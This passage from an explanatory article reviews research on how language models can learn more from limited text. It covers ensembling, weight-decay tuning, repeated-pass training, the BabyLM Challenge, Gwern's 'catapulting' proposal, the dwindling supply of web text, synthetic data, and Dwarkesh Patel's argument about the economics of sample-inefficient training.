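Ensembling, which means training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, worked better. Together, three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single network of any size. One theory is that a single network relies on a few of the useful patterns in its data, while separately trained networks happen to pick up different ones. Ensembling also adds parameters, so the result is a reason to doubt that their total number is what matters.

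Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found the same advantage with 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached a best loss of 3.35, and the fitted law predicted that more compute beyond that point would raise it. They brought the loss below 3.20 by adjusting the weight decay to each network's size and number of passes over the data, and by adding more networks to the ensemble.

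*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest data savings. It trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for up to 960 passes in total. Every two passes, the training program raised the learning rate to push the network away from its current solution, then lowered it and saved a copy. After a warm-up period, it also trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. The finished system averages the copies, giving more weight to those that help most on text kept out of training.

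The table shows how many times as much data each team's standard method would need to do equally well.

| Study | Method | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Also training on text with random tokens hidden | about 1.3 times |
| Kim and colleagues | One network of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.1 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Five such networks | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Infinitely many infinitely large networks (extrapolated) | 5.2 times |
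| Mandal and colleagues | Many copies, 960 passes | 12.9 times on loss, 16 times on three tests |

The savings were measured against different standard methods, so they cannot simply be ranked or multiplied together. Mandal and colleagues used the baseline of a public contest, and an ordinary ensemble of eight networks already achieved about a tenfold saving over that baseline. If a 13-fold saving also held at 10 trillion tokens, it would reduce the gap with people from 50,000-fold to about 4,000-fold. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

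The trained systems were still weak. Mandal and colleagues' best system correctly answered 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. A teenager who has heard and read 100 million words can hold a conversation about most of the subjects on the test.

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a pre-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained eight separate versions of it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the eight versions averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2 percent from ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues put the saving in data at 17.5 times. But much of that saving came from correcting poor settings in the standard method, since smaller batches alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

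In the BabyLM Challenge, contestants train the best language model they can on a fixed, human-scale amount of text. The first round drew more than 30 entries. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes the challenge's two collections of text, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million. In each, 39 percent of the text resembled what a child might hear or read. The paper also cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar. The simplicity of that speech is therefore unlikely to explain why children can learn from so little of it.

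### Gwern's catapulting proposal

Gwern suggests that the brain needs little data because it is so large. He thinks ordinary training stops at the nearest solution that predicts well, which is mostly a collection of memorised facts and shortcuts. Brains may instead pass through many poor solutions before reaching one that captures the general rule, as small networks do in grokking.

To reproduce this, he would train a network of at least 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words chosen for their variety. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall, and each rise would "catapult" the network out of its current solution. A very large network has more smooth paths between solutions, so it should move further without getting stuck. It would perform badly for most of its training and then start to generalise across many tasks at once.

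Such a network would retain little of its training text, because memorised details depend on precise parameter values that each jump disturbs. Gwern thinks this could explain why people forget most of what they read, while GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once. He compares language models to savants such as Kim Peek, who memorised books but could not explain many common proverbs.

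Gwern himself labels the explanation in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* "unlikely", though it is appealing. The results with repeated text partly fit it, since oversized networks, heavy regularisation and, in one case, a learning rate that rose and fell also helped in those experiments. However, the loss improved gradually, with no sudden change late in training, and the gains from enlarging a single network soon levelled off. These experiments do not rule out the explanation, because their largest network was more than 4,000 times smaller than the smallest Gwern has in mind.

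Child development is another difficulty for the proposal, because children talk well by the age of four, whereas the network would perform badly until the end. Gwern answers that each cycle could add a set of skills that the next one builds on, much as children develop in stages.

He proposes a cheaper test using arithmetic. Researchers would score small networks on only the hardest 0.1 percent of problems and check whether catapulting made them improve faster with scale. An average over all problems could hide the effect, because a network that relies on memorised answers and rules of thumb might still score higher overall.

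The full experiment may also be feasible. One pass through 100 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes about 6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what was used to train Chinchilla. The largest training run with a published compute estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for more than 8,000 passes. But each training step can't start until the previous one finishes, so adding more chips would shorten the run only up to a point.

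If Gwern is right, believers in scale were right that models need more parameters but wrong that they need more training tokens. Developers have instead moved toward training smaller models on more text.

### How much text is left

In 2023, the Skeptic in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate expected high-quality text to run out the next year. Baron and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and others that training datasets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. Both forecasts are about when developers will have used all the text once. Training can continue after that on repeated or newly generated text.

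The longer-term problem is that compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. According to figures cited by Kim and colleagues, the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Under the compute-optimal rule, four times the compute requires twice the tokens. After five years, training would require 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16 percent.

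Lovelace and colleagues point out that raw text is still abundant, but developers discard much of it because its quality is poor, and good text is especially scarce in mathematics, code and less widely used languages.

Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, can fill part of the gap. The Skeptic objected that new reasoning, unlike a game of Go, often has no clear test of success, and that searching through possible lines of thought would take an enormous amount of compute. He also said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. DeepSeek's results with R1-Zero have since weakened that objection for problems with checkable answers, although the base model may already have had those abilities.

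Patel now describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce synthetic data, since the model trains on its own successful attempts. The model needs some successes to start with, so developers still pay people to demonstrate skills it lacks. Patel says the companies that supply these demonstrations earn billions of dollars a year. On his account, models have improved mostly because developers have given them more and better data, and it is unclear whether they have become much better at learning from it.

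He supports this with an estimate that freely available models lag the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but they cannot copy its training methods that way, so he infers that data accounts for most of the progress. The inference is weak because methods also spread through published research and employees who change jobs.

Synthetic text can help even without a program to check it. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter network generate text, then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network had a lower loss than the best one they could train on the original text alone. The generated text contained no new facts about the world, so the new network must have learned more from the same 200 million tokens. This is a small step towards learning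 from as little data as people do, although it took more computation.

### When inefficient training still pays

Patel thinks AI companies don't need human-level sample efficiency to make money, because they can copy a trained model. He imagines a person who has to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the graduate could work on only one project at a time. A company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. If teaching it a skill costs 100 million dollars and customers use the skill a billion times, the training costs ten cents per use.

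For a task that comes up only 1,000 times, the same training would cost 100,000 dollars per use. Many office jobs consist largely of common tasks, which companies can train models for in advance, but others regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel puts software engineering in the second group and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

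The companies hope to handle such jobs by automating AI research and having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could find one. They might not need to learn like people to do so, since a model that can run many experiments and check the results could find a better training method through a long, wasteful search.
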